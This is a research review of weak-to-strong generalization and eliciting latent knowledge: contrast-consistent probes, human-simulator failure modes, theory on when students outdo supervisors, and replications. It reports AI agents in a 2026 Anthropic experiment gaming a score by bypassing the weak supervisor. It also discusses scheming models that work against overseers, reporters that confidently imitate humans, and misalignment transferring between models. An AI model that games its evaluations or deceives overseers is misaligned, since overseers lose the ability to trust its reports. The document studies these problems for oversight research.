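Radhakrishnan's main doubt was about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers. If models aren't scheming, researchers can compare all the methods directly by hiding the correct answers for some task and measuring which method gets closest to them. To prepare for scheming, he proposed having one team build models that try to defeat another team's method. He didn't see how anyone could be confident that weak-to-strong methods would pass this test, though he thought it might be unfairly harsh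 on some of them. A commenter on the post expected that no weak-to-strong method could pass, but that some scalable oversight methods would.

A critic argued in 2025 that weak-to-strong generalization is a model of the scalable oversight problem, useful for developing and testing solutions. The critic considered it a category mistake to treat it as a solution, or as a technique to combine with others, because the original paper had introduced it as an analogy for humans supervising superhuman systems. The critic asked what a weak-to-strong technique would consist of, beyond hoping that a strong model generalizes well from imperfect labels. The critic also asked why anyone would want a weak model's labels if the strong model isn't deceptive and could supply better ones itself.

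The first of these questions has a fairly concrete answer. The confidence loss, bootstrapping and generative fine-tuning are procedures that someone could apply to human labels. The small supervisor is part of the test bed, and Leike wrote that the eventual aim was to use human supervision. But the critic is right that the name covers both the procedures and the hope behind them. In several of his combinations, Leike specifies the weak-to-strong step only as "our best technique".

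The question about the strong model's own labels is harder to dismiss. Even a model with no deceptive intentions can answer as a typical person would, because pretraining taught it to predict human text. Labels from people also specify what those people want, which the model would otherwise have to guess. Still, for the largest models in the 2023 experiments, prompting was often competitive with fine-tuning, and where it was, the weak labels may have added little.

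Anthropic's 2026 experiment with AI agents provides the best recent evidence on how well the test bed predicts practical results. Two researchers spent seven days adapting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, using a model with half a billion weights to supervise one with 4 billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, using a server that scored each of their ideas, and reached a PGR of 0.97. Anthropic chose the problem partly because it has a single objective score, which makes it unusually easy to automate.

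The winning method did less well outside the chat task on which the agents had developed it, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The result shows that a nearly perfect score in the test bed isn't enough to establish that a method is useful elsewhere. It can't show that weak-to-strong methods fail on large models, because it came from one trial of one idea with a simple scoring method.

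The agents also tried to cheat. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the strong model choose the most common answer every time. Anthropic disqualified the result. The method would still have raised the PGR score, because the formula measures only the student's accuracy and not whether the student learned anything from weak supervision.

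Other researchers still describe the program in different ways. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists it as a separate research agenda, with an estimated 2 to 20 full-time researchers and two purposes: finding methods that supervise stronger models better than RLHF does, and tracking whether those methods fail as models improve. A 2025 post also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* calls it an approach to both alignment and capabilities. The post compares it to Christiano's older proposal of iterated distillation and amplification, in which people use AI help to produce better training labels than they could alone. Weak-to-strong training skips that step and trains the strong model directly on the weak labels.

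### How far it is a successor

Burns worked on both programs. Leike wrote that he probably wouldn't have thought of the weak-to-strong approach himself, but that its value was quickly clear once Burns had proposed it. The central example in Leike's post is the CCS paper's problem of getting a model to tell the truth about questions too hard for people. He proposes to train the model on questions people can answer and hope that it extends the concept of truth to the rest.

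Burns and colleagues cite CCS in a single sentence of the 2023 paper, as one of several recent experimental studies related to eliciting latent knowledge. They describe their own setup as a general way to study that problem and honesty across many tasks. They don't present it as an improved version of CCS or say that it makes label-free methods unnecessary.

Research on the internal representation of truth also continued separately. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) puts weak-to-strong generalization under scalable oversight and discusses the 2022 paper in a different section, on honesty. But the weak-to-strong section also cites the 2022 paper, because training a student to be self-consistent might improve how it generalizes. Anthropic's researchers also ask for test beds with supervisors of varying quality, and for comparisons between tasks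 in a model's training data and tasks that are new to it.

"Successor" therefore describes the research aim well but not the method. Burns kept trying to elicit what a model knows in a way that might still work beyond human ability, but the new program didn't continue the work of reading a model's beliefs without using its answers. It did give researchers a setting for testing label-free methods against others. For example, they could train a CCS probe on a strong model, use a weak supervisor's labels only to decide which of the probe's two groups is true, and calculate the PGR.

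## Whether both programs risk learning what a human would say

Both programs could produce a human simulator, which predicts what a human would say instead of reporting what is true. CCS looks for answers that are opposite for a statement and its negation, and human opinions fit that pattern just as the truth does. In weak-to-strong training, a student that predicts its supervisor's mistakes matches the training labels better than one that gives the right answers.

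### Six statements and five features

A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose people are confident about all six of these statements, but wrong about the last two:

| Statement | Truth | What people say |
|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | True | True |
| 22+59=237 | False | False |
| Paris is in France | True | True |
| Dogs lay eggs | False | False |
| Bats are blind | False | True |
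| Goldfish can remember things for months | True | False |

Suppose also that a model represents both columns. The truth feature assigns a probability of 0.9 to each true statement and 0.1 to its negation, and the reverse for each false statement. The opinion feature assigns probabilities in the same way, but based on whether people say the statement is true. For each of the six statements, both features have a consistency loss of [0.9 − (1 − 0.1)]² = 0 and a confidence loss of 0.1² = 0.01.

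The next table compares these two features with three others. The last column is the average cross-entropy when people's answers are the training labels.

| What the feature tracks | CCS loss | Human labels matched | Loss on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.01 | 4 of 6 | 0.84 |
| What people say | 0.01 | 6 of 6 | 0.11 |
| The truth, reversed | 0.01 | 2 of 6 | 1.57 |
| What people say, reversed | 0.01 | 0 of 6 | 2.30 |
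| Whether the statement is about an animal | 0.01 | 3 of 6 | 1.20 |

The CCS loss is the same in every row, as the proof in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* implies. Adding more statements of the same kind would not change this.

Human labels rule out both reversed features and the animal feature, which is about the wrong topic. But they favor human opinion over the other remaining feature.

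More data makes this worse. Each statement that people get wrong adds about 2.2 more to the truth feature's total loss than to the opinion feature's (the difference between −log 0.1 and −log 0.9). Suppose training initially favors the truth, perhaps because the model represents it more simply, and this head start is worth a fixed amount *C* of total loss. With *N* examples, of which people mislabel a fraction *e*, human opinion becomes the better fit when:

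2.2 · *e* · *N* > *C*

If *C* is 100, this happens after about 4,500 examples when people mislabel 1 percent of them, and after about 45,000 when they mislabel 0.1 percent. Real training is messier, but the formula shows why better labels might only delay the problem if the remaining mistakes are predictable.

Under the 2023 confidence loss, the label "true" can't overturn the student's own answer on the statement about bats once *α* reaches 0.75. The loss therefore preserves that answer whether it is a correct "false" or a copied mistake.

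### How much the students copied

In 2023, Burns and colleagues looked for copying by tracking students' accuracy during training. On reward modeling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The students seem to have been learning the supervisor's errors. They had not yet seen any example twice, so memorizing particular examples can't explain the drop. When the student and supervisor were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising.

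The team estimated the damage by stopping each student at its most accurate point. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out examples. These estimates may be slightly too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck.

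The confidence loss reduced the problem. On the language tasks, when the gap between the weak and strong models was wide, using the correct answers instead of the weak labels to decide when to stop training gained about 15 points with naive fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

The researchers also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a supervisor gets 70 right, and its student gives the same answer on 65 of those and on 15 of the 30 the supervisor gets wrong. The student corrects the other 15 mistakes, so it is right on 80 questions. It also agrees with its supervisor on 80, which is 10 more than a perfect student would, because it repeats half of the supervisor's mistakes.

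On all three kinds of task, naively trained students often agreed with their supervisors at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. On the language tasks, the confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor's answers.

The most encouraging result was that larger students shared fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to imitate its supervisor and was trained to do so. On chess, students' overall agreement with their supervisors also fell as the students grew larger.

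But on a task with two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right. A larger student has more knowledge, so it would share fewer of its supervisor's errors even if it were just as prone to copying. A small student may give the same wrong answer as its supervisor because it has the same gap in its knowledge. The trend is therefore good evidence that larger students did better where their supervisors failed, but weaker evidence that copying was harder for them.

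*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) addresses the related question of how a student with 60 percent accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70 percent accuracy and reach 75 percent. It proposes that the two models have learned different things, and that the student can therefore improve on its supervisor by combining their knowledge as well as by avoiding imitation.

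### Predictable and random mistakes

Burns and colleagues then built supervisors whose mistakes they could control. They trained linear probes on a medium-sized model's activations on the SciQ science questions. The student used every number in the activations, while each supervisor used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the other numbers. The supervisors' accuracy ranged from 57.6 to 84.5 percent.

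Students of these supervisors improved on them very little, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement still fell short of 100 percent, probably because the students were trained on a limited number of examples and with a mild penalty on large weights.

For comparison, the team made labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained on these labels did substantially better than the labels themselves. If 30 percent of labels are wrong at random, no feature of a question predicts which ones, so with enough data the errors cancel out, and the best a student can do is learn the correct answer and be about 70 percent confident in it.

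To make a third set of labels with both kinds of error, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from the supervisor with 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the noise but kept the systematic mistakes. Human labels probably contain both kinds of error. If so, training on many people's answers should remove their careless mistakes but keep the misconceptions they share, which would produce a very good model of considered human opinion.

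Another experiment held the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed only which labels were wrong. The researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions on which the ceiling model was least sure, or the ones it answered correctly with the most confidence. They tried this on three datasets, and the results varied greatly depending on which labels they flipped.

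The type of error also affected how students' performance changed during training. Students trained on labels from a real weak model often improved for a while, then started to learn its errors. They learned the "longest question" errors much faster. With random errors, they often improved throughout training. The confidence loss could help even when errors were easy to predict.

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what its student will learn. A human supervisor with 90 percent accuracy might produce a worse student than a small model with 80 percent accuracy if the human's mistakes are more predictable.

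### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question, giving the weak model's answer as the speaker's opinion (for example, "I think this is correct"), and asked what the student thought. The student could then match every label just by reading the prompt. A footnote in their paper equates imitating the supervisor with the human simulator of the ELK report.

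| Average PGR | Naive fine-tuning | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | About 0.2 | About 0.8 |
| Supervisor's answer in the prompt | 0.002 | 0.046 |

Nearly all of the weak-to-strong effect disappeared. The students presumably knew as much about the questions as before, so the drop came from a change in what was easiest to learn. Results with the confidence loss varied between tasks (the reported uncertainty on the 0.046 is 0.108), and students still recovered a meaningful share of the gap on several.

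The confidence loss may have failed because it took effect too late. If a student learns to repeat the prompt while *α* is still low, its predictions already match the supervisor's by the time the confidence term begins to reinforce them. The team didn't test this explanation, but it follows from how the target works.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* used almost the same prompts, which also included the question "What do you think?" These prompts led unsupervised probes to learn Alice's opinion.

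The two results are similar but have different causes. The CCS loss didn't favor Alice's opinion over the tone of the review, and the probes found her opinion because it was prominent. In the OpenAI experiment, the stated opinion was the training label, so repeating it minimized the loss on that label. Prominence mattered there too, since students trained on the same labels did much better when the prompt didn't contain them.

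How strongly a prompt has to state an opinion also depends on the model. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the Google researchers got a similarly clear result only after repeating Alice's view several times.

### Why people may be easier to copy than small models

A future student would not find its supervisor's answer in the prompt, but it might be able to predict it. Burns and colleagues called this concern imitation saliency, and listed it as one of two main ways in which their experiments differ from the problem they care about. (The other is pretraining leakage.)

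Pretraining teaches language models extensively to predict what people write, but the students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting their supervisor, a smaller model from the GPT-4 family. They could copy its errors only by learning them from a limited number of labels during fine-tuning. A student with a human supervisor might already have a feature for "what a person would say", and fine-tuning would only have to connect that feature to the output.

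The encouraging trend with model size could then reverse. A larger model is better at answering questions, which helps it resist a supervisor's errors, but it is also better at predicting people. In the 2023 experiments, larger models improved much more at answering questions than in any ability to predict small models, so the results can't show which ability would matter more with human labels. The team acknowledged that this may have made their results look too good.

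Human mistakes also have different causes from a small model's. A small model may fail at a question because it can't follow a long passage, and a larger model may have no simple way to represent which passages those are. People often make the same mistake because they share a source of error, such as a popular myth or misleading evidence. In the vault example, everyone who watches the camera takes the fake diamond for the real one, and a model that has learned how the trick works can predict that mistake exactly.

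The team proposed checking for this problem by having young schoolchildren label data for its strongest models. Adults would know the correct answers, and the models would have been trained on plenty of text about how children think. If the strong models did as well with children's labels as with labels from an equally accurate small model, imitation saliency would be less of a concern. Experiments with rules such as "the longest questions are wrong" can't replace this test, because those errors are predictable from a simple rule rather than from text about how people think.

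### Models that imitate a mistaken person

The experiments so far don't show what happens inside a model that has learned to give someone else's wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that make this easier to study. They fine-tuned open language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

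They then trained probes on the activations for Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Alice gives the correct answer, so a probe could succeed on her questions by tracking either the correct answer or what the model was about to output. These differ in Bob's prompts, so the test resembles the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator, with Bob as the human.

The probes mostly tracked the correct answer, particularly in the middle layers. In later layers, closer to the output, their behavior became less predictable. The authors scored the probes with a version of PGR on which 0 percent corresponds to a probe trained to give Bob's answers and 100 percent to one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts:

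| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled contrast pairs | 75% | Not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Clustering | 54% | 36% |

The labeled probe's 75 percent shows that imitation does not necessarily erase the truth or make it hard to find. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's prompts, it recovered about 98 percent, so the model still contained almost all of the information.

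CCS did much worse when it was trained on all the data instead of only easy questions with Alice's name. People can confirm that the model answers those easy questions truthfully, so selecting them gives a method useful information even if it never sees a label. The full data also included Bob's answers, which may have provided a competing feature. The 15 percent result better reflects CCS as Burns intended it, on unlabeled questions that no one has sorted. Even that result relied on correct labels to decide which side of the probe meant "true".

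These results are more encouraging for using labels than the 2023 prompt experiment, but Alice's labels were correct and covered only easy questions, while a weak supervisor labels everything and gets some of it wrong. The models had also learned the correct answers first, and Bob's errors were only a light addition. A model that has read billions of human sentences may represent human misconceptions much more thoroughly than these models represented Bob's errors.

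### One obstacle or two

The experiments are compatible with several views of how the two programs' difficulties are related. On one view, both face the same obstacle because their methods lack information that distinguishes truth from human opinion, and so may find either. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* supports this view. It predicts that adding more consistency rules to future label-free methods would not solve the problem, because a simulated person's beliefs would satisfy the new rules as well.

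That prediction depends on whose beliefs the model simulates. Someone who replied to Burns in 2022 suggested testing longer inferences, for example whether a feature that accepts "P" and "if P, then Q" also accepts "Q". Real people often fail such tests, so a faithful simulation of an inconsistent person would fail too, while a very capable model should be more consistent. But a model might instead represent the views of the best-informed human writers, which could be highly consistent and still wrong about things no human has discovered.

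Another view is that the programs face different obstacles. CCS favors neither feature, while weak labels with predictable errors favor imitation, and more strongly as the data grows.

This difference affects which remedies work. Suppose researchers have ten questions with known answers that most people get wrong. If CCS has produced two probes, one for truth and one for opinion, those ten questions are enough to tell them apart. But adding the same questions to a million weak labels would hardly change the training loss. Researchers could still use them to decide when to stop training, though ten questions would give a very noisy estimate.

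A third view, which builds on Christiano's condition from 2022, is that both programs depend on the truth being simpler to decode from the model than the alternatives. If human opinion is simpler to decode, both are likely to find that instead.

This view explains more of the evidence than the others. In the SciQ experiment, the students could copy the supervisor using only some of the numbers they used to answer correctly, and they did copy it. When the supervisor's errors were random, no simple rule could reproduce them, and the students learned the truth. Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt made copying simpler and removed the benefit of a strong student. Alice's opinion had the same effect on the unsupervised probes.

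Tests of other methods support the same conclusion. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to math problems and added a distracting feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the feature was a character who agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggested that a person's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

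Labels for easy questions didn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In the test with political claims, one of the probes that sorted by political leaning instead of factual accuracy had been trained on correct labels for simple comparisons of numbers, so it wasn't copying human errors. Its failure is closer to the problem with CCS, and suggests that even with perfect labels on easy questions, a probe can learn whichever feature is most prominent.

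*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests the opposite extreme, a concept that isn't salient at all. The researchers imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used their label-free method to judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. A few labels could have revealed this preference, so salience is a stricter requirement without labels.

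Simplicity therefore can't be the whole explanation. CCS works only if truth is more prominent than every other feature that passes its test. Weak-to-strong training can work despite many of those features, because the labels rule them out, but truth must be enough simpler than human opinion to outweigh the errors in the labels. In the earlier formula, *C* must exceed 2.2 · *e* · *N*, not just zero. One program could therefore fail where the other succeeds, even though they share a condition.

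It is also unclear whether the condition will hold for more capable models. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account of the proposals it received, considers cases in which a human simulator is much simpler and faster than a direct translator. The results from Bob and Alice are evidence that, on questions people can answer, truth can be easy to decode in current models. No experiment here measures how easy it would be to decode something people don't understand.

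### What confidence can and can't separate

Burns's test for telling a model's belief from a human's uses questions that people can't answer, on which only the feature for the model's belief should be confident. The table shows what each loss would favor on one such question, where the correct answer is "true" and the human label is 0.5. The last row uses *α* = 0.75 and a rounding threshold of 0.5.

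| Loss | Confident and right (0.9) | Undecided (0.5) | Confident and wrong (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Human label, naive | 1.20 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Human label, confidence loss | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

When a supervisor is undecided on a question, naive fine-tuning favors a student that is equally undecided. CCS and the 2023 confidence loss both favor a confident answer, so on such questions they discourage a model from simulating a human, but neither favors the right answer over the wrong one.

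This advantage disappears when people are confidently wrong. On the statement about bats, the truth feature and the opinion feature are both confident, and their CCS losses are equal. The human label favors the opinion feature, which is wrong. This case is more dangerous because people who know they are unsure can at least look for more evidence.

Burns's answer to this problem works only if the feature that tracks the model's belief on questions where people have no opinion also tracks it on questions where people are deceived. The experiment with Alice and the companies gives a reason to doubt that, because a researcher who checked the CCS probes only on animals and films would have accepted even the ones that reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies.

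A human simulator might also be confident where people aren't. *ELK prize results* describes such a reporter as a counterexample to several of the submitted proposals. The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a human would consider consistent with the evidence, then answers as if that situation were real. Asked about a vault that people can't see into, it would give definite, consistent answers, but they would be guesses. It would pass a test that checks only for confidence. Researchers could catch it if they knew some of the correct answers, but then they would no longer be relying on confidence alone.

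This reporter is hypothetical, but existing methods give confident answers to questions that have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political value judgments, and tested whether methods would be confident about the math and undecided about the politics. They measured how much of the variation in the methods' scores came from the math. Ideally this would be near 100 percent, while at 50 percent the scores for the two kinds of question would be about equally spread out. Every label-free method, and every method trained on easy labels, stayed below 60 percent, even though some were good at judging the math.

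Some of these scores may reflect political leaning, since liberal and conservative claims can differ widely on a feature unrelated to truth. This is a particular problem for Burns's test, because a feature that is confident on questions without a human consensus might represent either the model's knowledge or one group's opinion.

Another reply to Burns in 2022 proposed a way to avoid choosing between the features. If the goal is to prevent harm, people could reject any action that at least one consistent and prominent feature classifies as bad. In the vault, the human feature would classify the plan that ends with a perfect fake as good, but the model's own belief would be that the diamond is gone, so people would reject the plan. They would also reject safe plans that only look bad to them. The rule needs a limit on which features count as prominent, because for any action, some logically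 consistent feature classifies it as bad. The rule can only veto plans, so someone who wants to know whether bats are blind would still have to decide which feature to believe.

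## Later theory and tests of when a student outdoes its supervisor

Starting in 2024, researchers tried to work out mathematically when a student becomes more accurate than the supervisor whose labels it learned from. The answer depends largely on which of the supervisor's errors the student can reproduce. Most of this theory covers simple models, often linear ones, so it explains how the effect can arise but can't predict how much a particular language model will gain.

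### The gain is at least the disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), studied tasks where the answer is a number. They measured error as the average squared distance from the correct answer. They also measured the average squared distance between the student's answers and the weak labels, which they called the misfit. Under certain conditions, they proved that:

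student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the amount it disagrees with the weak labels.

In an invented example, the input is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer equals the input. The student can learn only straight lines.

| Input | Correct answer | Weak label | Student's best line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
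| 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The supervisor's average squared error is (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.27. The student is always 0.3 too high, so its average squared error is 0.09. The misfit is (0.09 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.18, which equals the supervisor's error minus the student's.

The weak labels are 0.3 too high on average, and they also have errors that zigzag around a straight line. The student can only fit a straight line, so it drops the zigzag but keeps the full 0.3 error, since a line can be too high everywhere.

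The proof is geometric, treating each function as a point and squared error as squared distance. Training then finds the point in the student's set that is closest to the weak labels. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions, the lines from this closest point to the weak labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

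The theorem assumes that the set is convex and contains the truth, and that the student finds the best possible fit. The set is convex if developers train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed representation, but generally not if they fine-tune the whole network. Charikar and colleagues also proved a looser version for a student that comes close to the truth and sees a limited number of examples. In their experiments with synthetic data and molecular properties, the actual gain closely followed the misfit.

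In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) later removed the need for a convex set. For cross-entropy, their analysis suggests that a student can do better by making more decisive predictions, which gives some theoretical support for the confidence loss.

The inequality also shows when the student will only imitate its supervisor. If the student's set of functions includes the supervisor's own, the closest fit to the weak labels is a perfect copy, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. With unlimited data, extra capacity can therefore make copying easier. The student benefits from a representation that can express the truth but not the supervisor's errors. This is discouraging for human supervision, because a model that has learned to predict human writing can probably express many human mistakes.

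### Limited data can prevent copying

A student that can represent its supervisor exactly may still not copy it if it sees too few labels. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied such a student, a linear classifier that has more features than training examples and matches every weak label in training. As the number of weak labels grows, the student's accuracy on new examples can rise from chance to nearly perfect, even when the supervisor barely beats chance. This can happen because the direction that determines the correct answer is more prominent in the student's features than in the supervisor's.

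More weak labels don't always help the student. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave the teacher and student the same linear model and the same training rule. The student outperformed its teacher only when the number of weak labels was in an intermediate range, because it had too little signal below that range and learned the teacher's errors above it. In some settings there were two such ranges, or the range covered every case with fewer labels than features. They point to a similar pattern that Busbridge and colleagues found in large language models, where adding teacher-labeled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

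*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its framework, both the base model and the weak labels are biased, and training the base model on those labels doesn't converge on the truth even with unlimited data. Wu and Sahai's positive result depends on more favorable assumptions about the student's features, so these theories don't contradict one another. To tell which one applies to a real model, we would need to know how the supervisor's errors relate to the model's representation.

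### The same disagreement can be good or bad

Misfit would be a useful guide because people can measure it without knowing the correct answers. But the guarantee requires the true function to be among those the student can learn, and checking this requires the correct answers.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best teacher. In one of its examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors.

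Another example describes two possible worlds with the same inputs, weak labels and student, but different correct answers. The student's misfit with the first supervisor is 1 in both worlds, but its error is 1 higher than that supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. A small set of correct labels could tell these worlds apart, but no method that uses only unlabeled data could. The number of labels needed to choose among supervisors depends more on the number of supervisors than on the size of the student's representation.

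### Drawing out a feature from pretraining

Most of these analyses take the student's features as fixed, while Burns and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the whole model. They suspected this made the right concept more salient. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026), Awano and Suzuki analyzed a simplified neural network in which something like this happens.

Each prompt and reply is a list *x* of *d* numbers, and the correct reward is a sum over *K* tasks:

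*r*(*x*) = *r*₁(*θ*₁ · *x*) + … + *r*_K(*θ*_K · *x*)

Each task depends on *x* only through its own direction *θ*. The strong model's pretraining has narrowed each direction to a smaller space with *s* dimensions, but has not determined the direction itself. This partial knowledge is the latent knowledge in the theory.

The weak model is a small network that has already learned one of the tasks. The strong model has a separate group of neurons for each task. It generates examples that lie almost entirely in the target task's smaller space, and the weak model scores them. The strong model then trains on a fixed mathematical transformation of those scores.

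Awano and Suzuki proved that about *s*^(3/2) training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to align a constant fraction of the target neurons with the correct direction. The number doesn't depend on *d*. If pretraining had narrowed *d* = 10,000 dimensions down to *s* = 100, the formula would give about 1,000 steps, before constants and logarithms.

They also proved that neurons for other tasks roughly keep their directions during weak-to-strong training, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on correct scores, with examples from the whole space, can overwrite them when the tasks are similar. In a simulation with *d* = 1,024 and *s* = 128, target neurons that started sufficiently aligned reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) within 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training. With ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had not finished learning after 20 million steps, and neurons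 for the other task had drifted toward the target direction.

The theorems need several conditions:

- The smaller space from pretraining contains the correct direction, and the target neurons start almost entirely inside it.
- Nearly all the examples the strong model generates lie in that space.
- Every neuron in the weak model already points close to the correct direction.
- The target reward function is symmetric around zero.
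- To protect the other tasks, they must have enough neurons relative to their weight in the reward.

Even then, the theorem doesn't show that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the target task. The alignment it guarantees is limited by the weak model's errors. Awano and Suzuki count the student as better because it learns the task while keeping other abilities the weak model never had. PGR doesn't measure those other abilities. The theory also doesn't include a competing feature for human opinion, since it assumes the supervisor is already close to the truth. It shows how weak labels could draw out a pretrained feature, but not that they would draw out truth rather than what people believe.

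### Replications and attempts to improve the result

In its replication with two models from 2024 (Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B), EleutherAI also tested a range of additions to ordinary weak-to-strong training:

| Addition | Result |
|---|---|
| The student relabels its training data, and a fresh copy trains on the new labels | No consistent gain after two rounds |
| A penalty for indecision that uses the student's unrounded predictions | Not convincingly better than the ordinary loss |
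| Training only on examples the student is unsure about | Not convincingly better than the ordinary loss |
| Using a probe trained on the weak labels in place of the student | Worse overall, and very poor on some datasets |
| Removing the examples where a probe disagrees most with the weak label | Worse overall |
| Training the student on a probe's predictions | Worse overall |

EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. But the additions to this training also all rely on whatever is already prominent in the strong model, and none of them provides new information about which labels are correct.

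A filter may help more if it has better information. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a network that uses the weak teacher's activations to predict whether each of the teacher's labels is correct, so that the student can train on the more trustworthy ones. On general-knowledge questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, students trained this way did about as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. Each student could then teach the next, and results improved further at each step. The network presumably needs some examples with known answers to learn from, so the method may reduce the need for correct labels but not eliminate it.

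Misleading patterns in the data are another obstacle, for example when photos of water birds usually show water in the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) tests ten teacher–student pairs on image datasets with such patterns. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about, which consistently and substantially outperformed ordinary weak-to-strong training.

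Anthropic's 2026 project with AI agents also tested older methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues list four that people tuned by hand on a chat preference task: training on all the weak labels, training on the most confident ones, label-free elicitation, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one. The best of them recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so preference tasks were still hard for these methods more than two years after the original paper.

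The method that brought no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 0.78 with the small models, so it wasn't the agents' best one. Wen and colleagues said the method failed because the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. This fits the idea that the right concept must already be salient. But they had asked the model only for a one-word choice between two replies, and suspected that a better way of asking might have worked.

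The weak supervisors in these language-model experiments were models, so the results don't show whether students would copy people's mistakes more readily. There is also little evidence about supervisors with bad intentions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned weak model could pass its misalignment on to a stronger one. The researchers couldn't test how vulnerable the method is because they lacked a suitable dataset of malicious human labels.

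### Correct answers inside models that answer wrongly

Mallen and colleagues tested latent knowledge more directly with "quirky" models, which make systematic errors when the name Bob is in the prompt. The models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 12 billion weights. Their best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, or 75 percent, as reported earlier, when Bob's questions were also harder than the training questions. Recovery improved with more capable base models.

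People using such a probe would have to choose a layer without testing the probe on Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues proposed using the earliest layer where the probe's performance above chance is at least 95 percent of the best layer's, measured on the kind of questions used for training. This avoids the less predictable later layers.

One advantage of CCS over the supervised probes was that its performance on checkable questions was a better guide to its performance elsewhere. If it did well on Alice's easy questions, it usually did well on Bob's hard ones too. But it was very sensitive to wording. When the researchers varied the style of the prompts for Mistral 7B, CCS's PGR fell from 0.67 to −0.01, while the best supervised probe's fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS's PGR back up to 0.52.

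They also tried to detect when the model's output shouldn't be trusted, without finding the correct answer. They recorded the probes' outputs across all layers for Alice's easy questions, then flagged any new question with a very different pattern. Given one of Bob's hard questions and one of Alice's, the best detectors rated Bob's as more unusual about 95 percent of the time. Detection was nearly perfect on most datasets where the model clearly behaved differently for Bob, and weaker where it didn't. This suggests the detectors weren't just responding to his name.

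### Detecting tampered measurements

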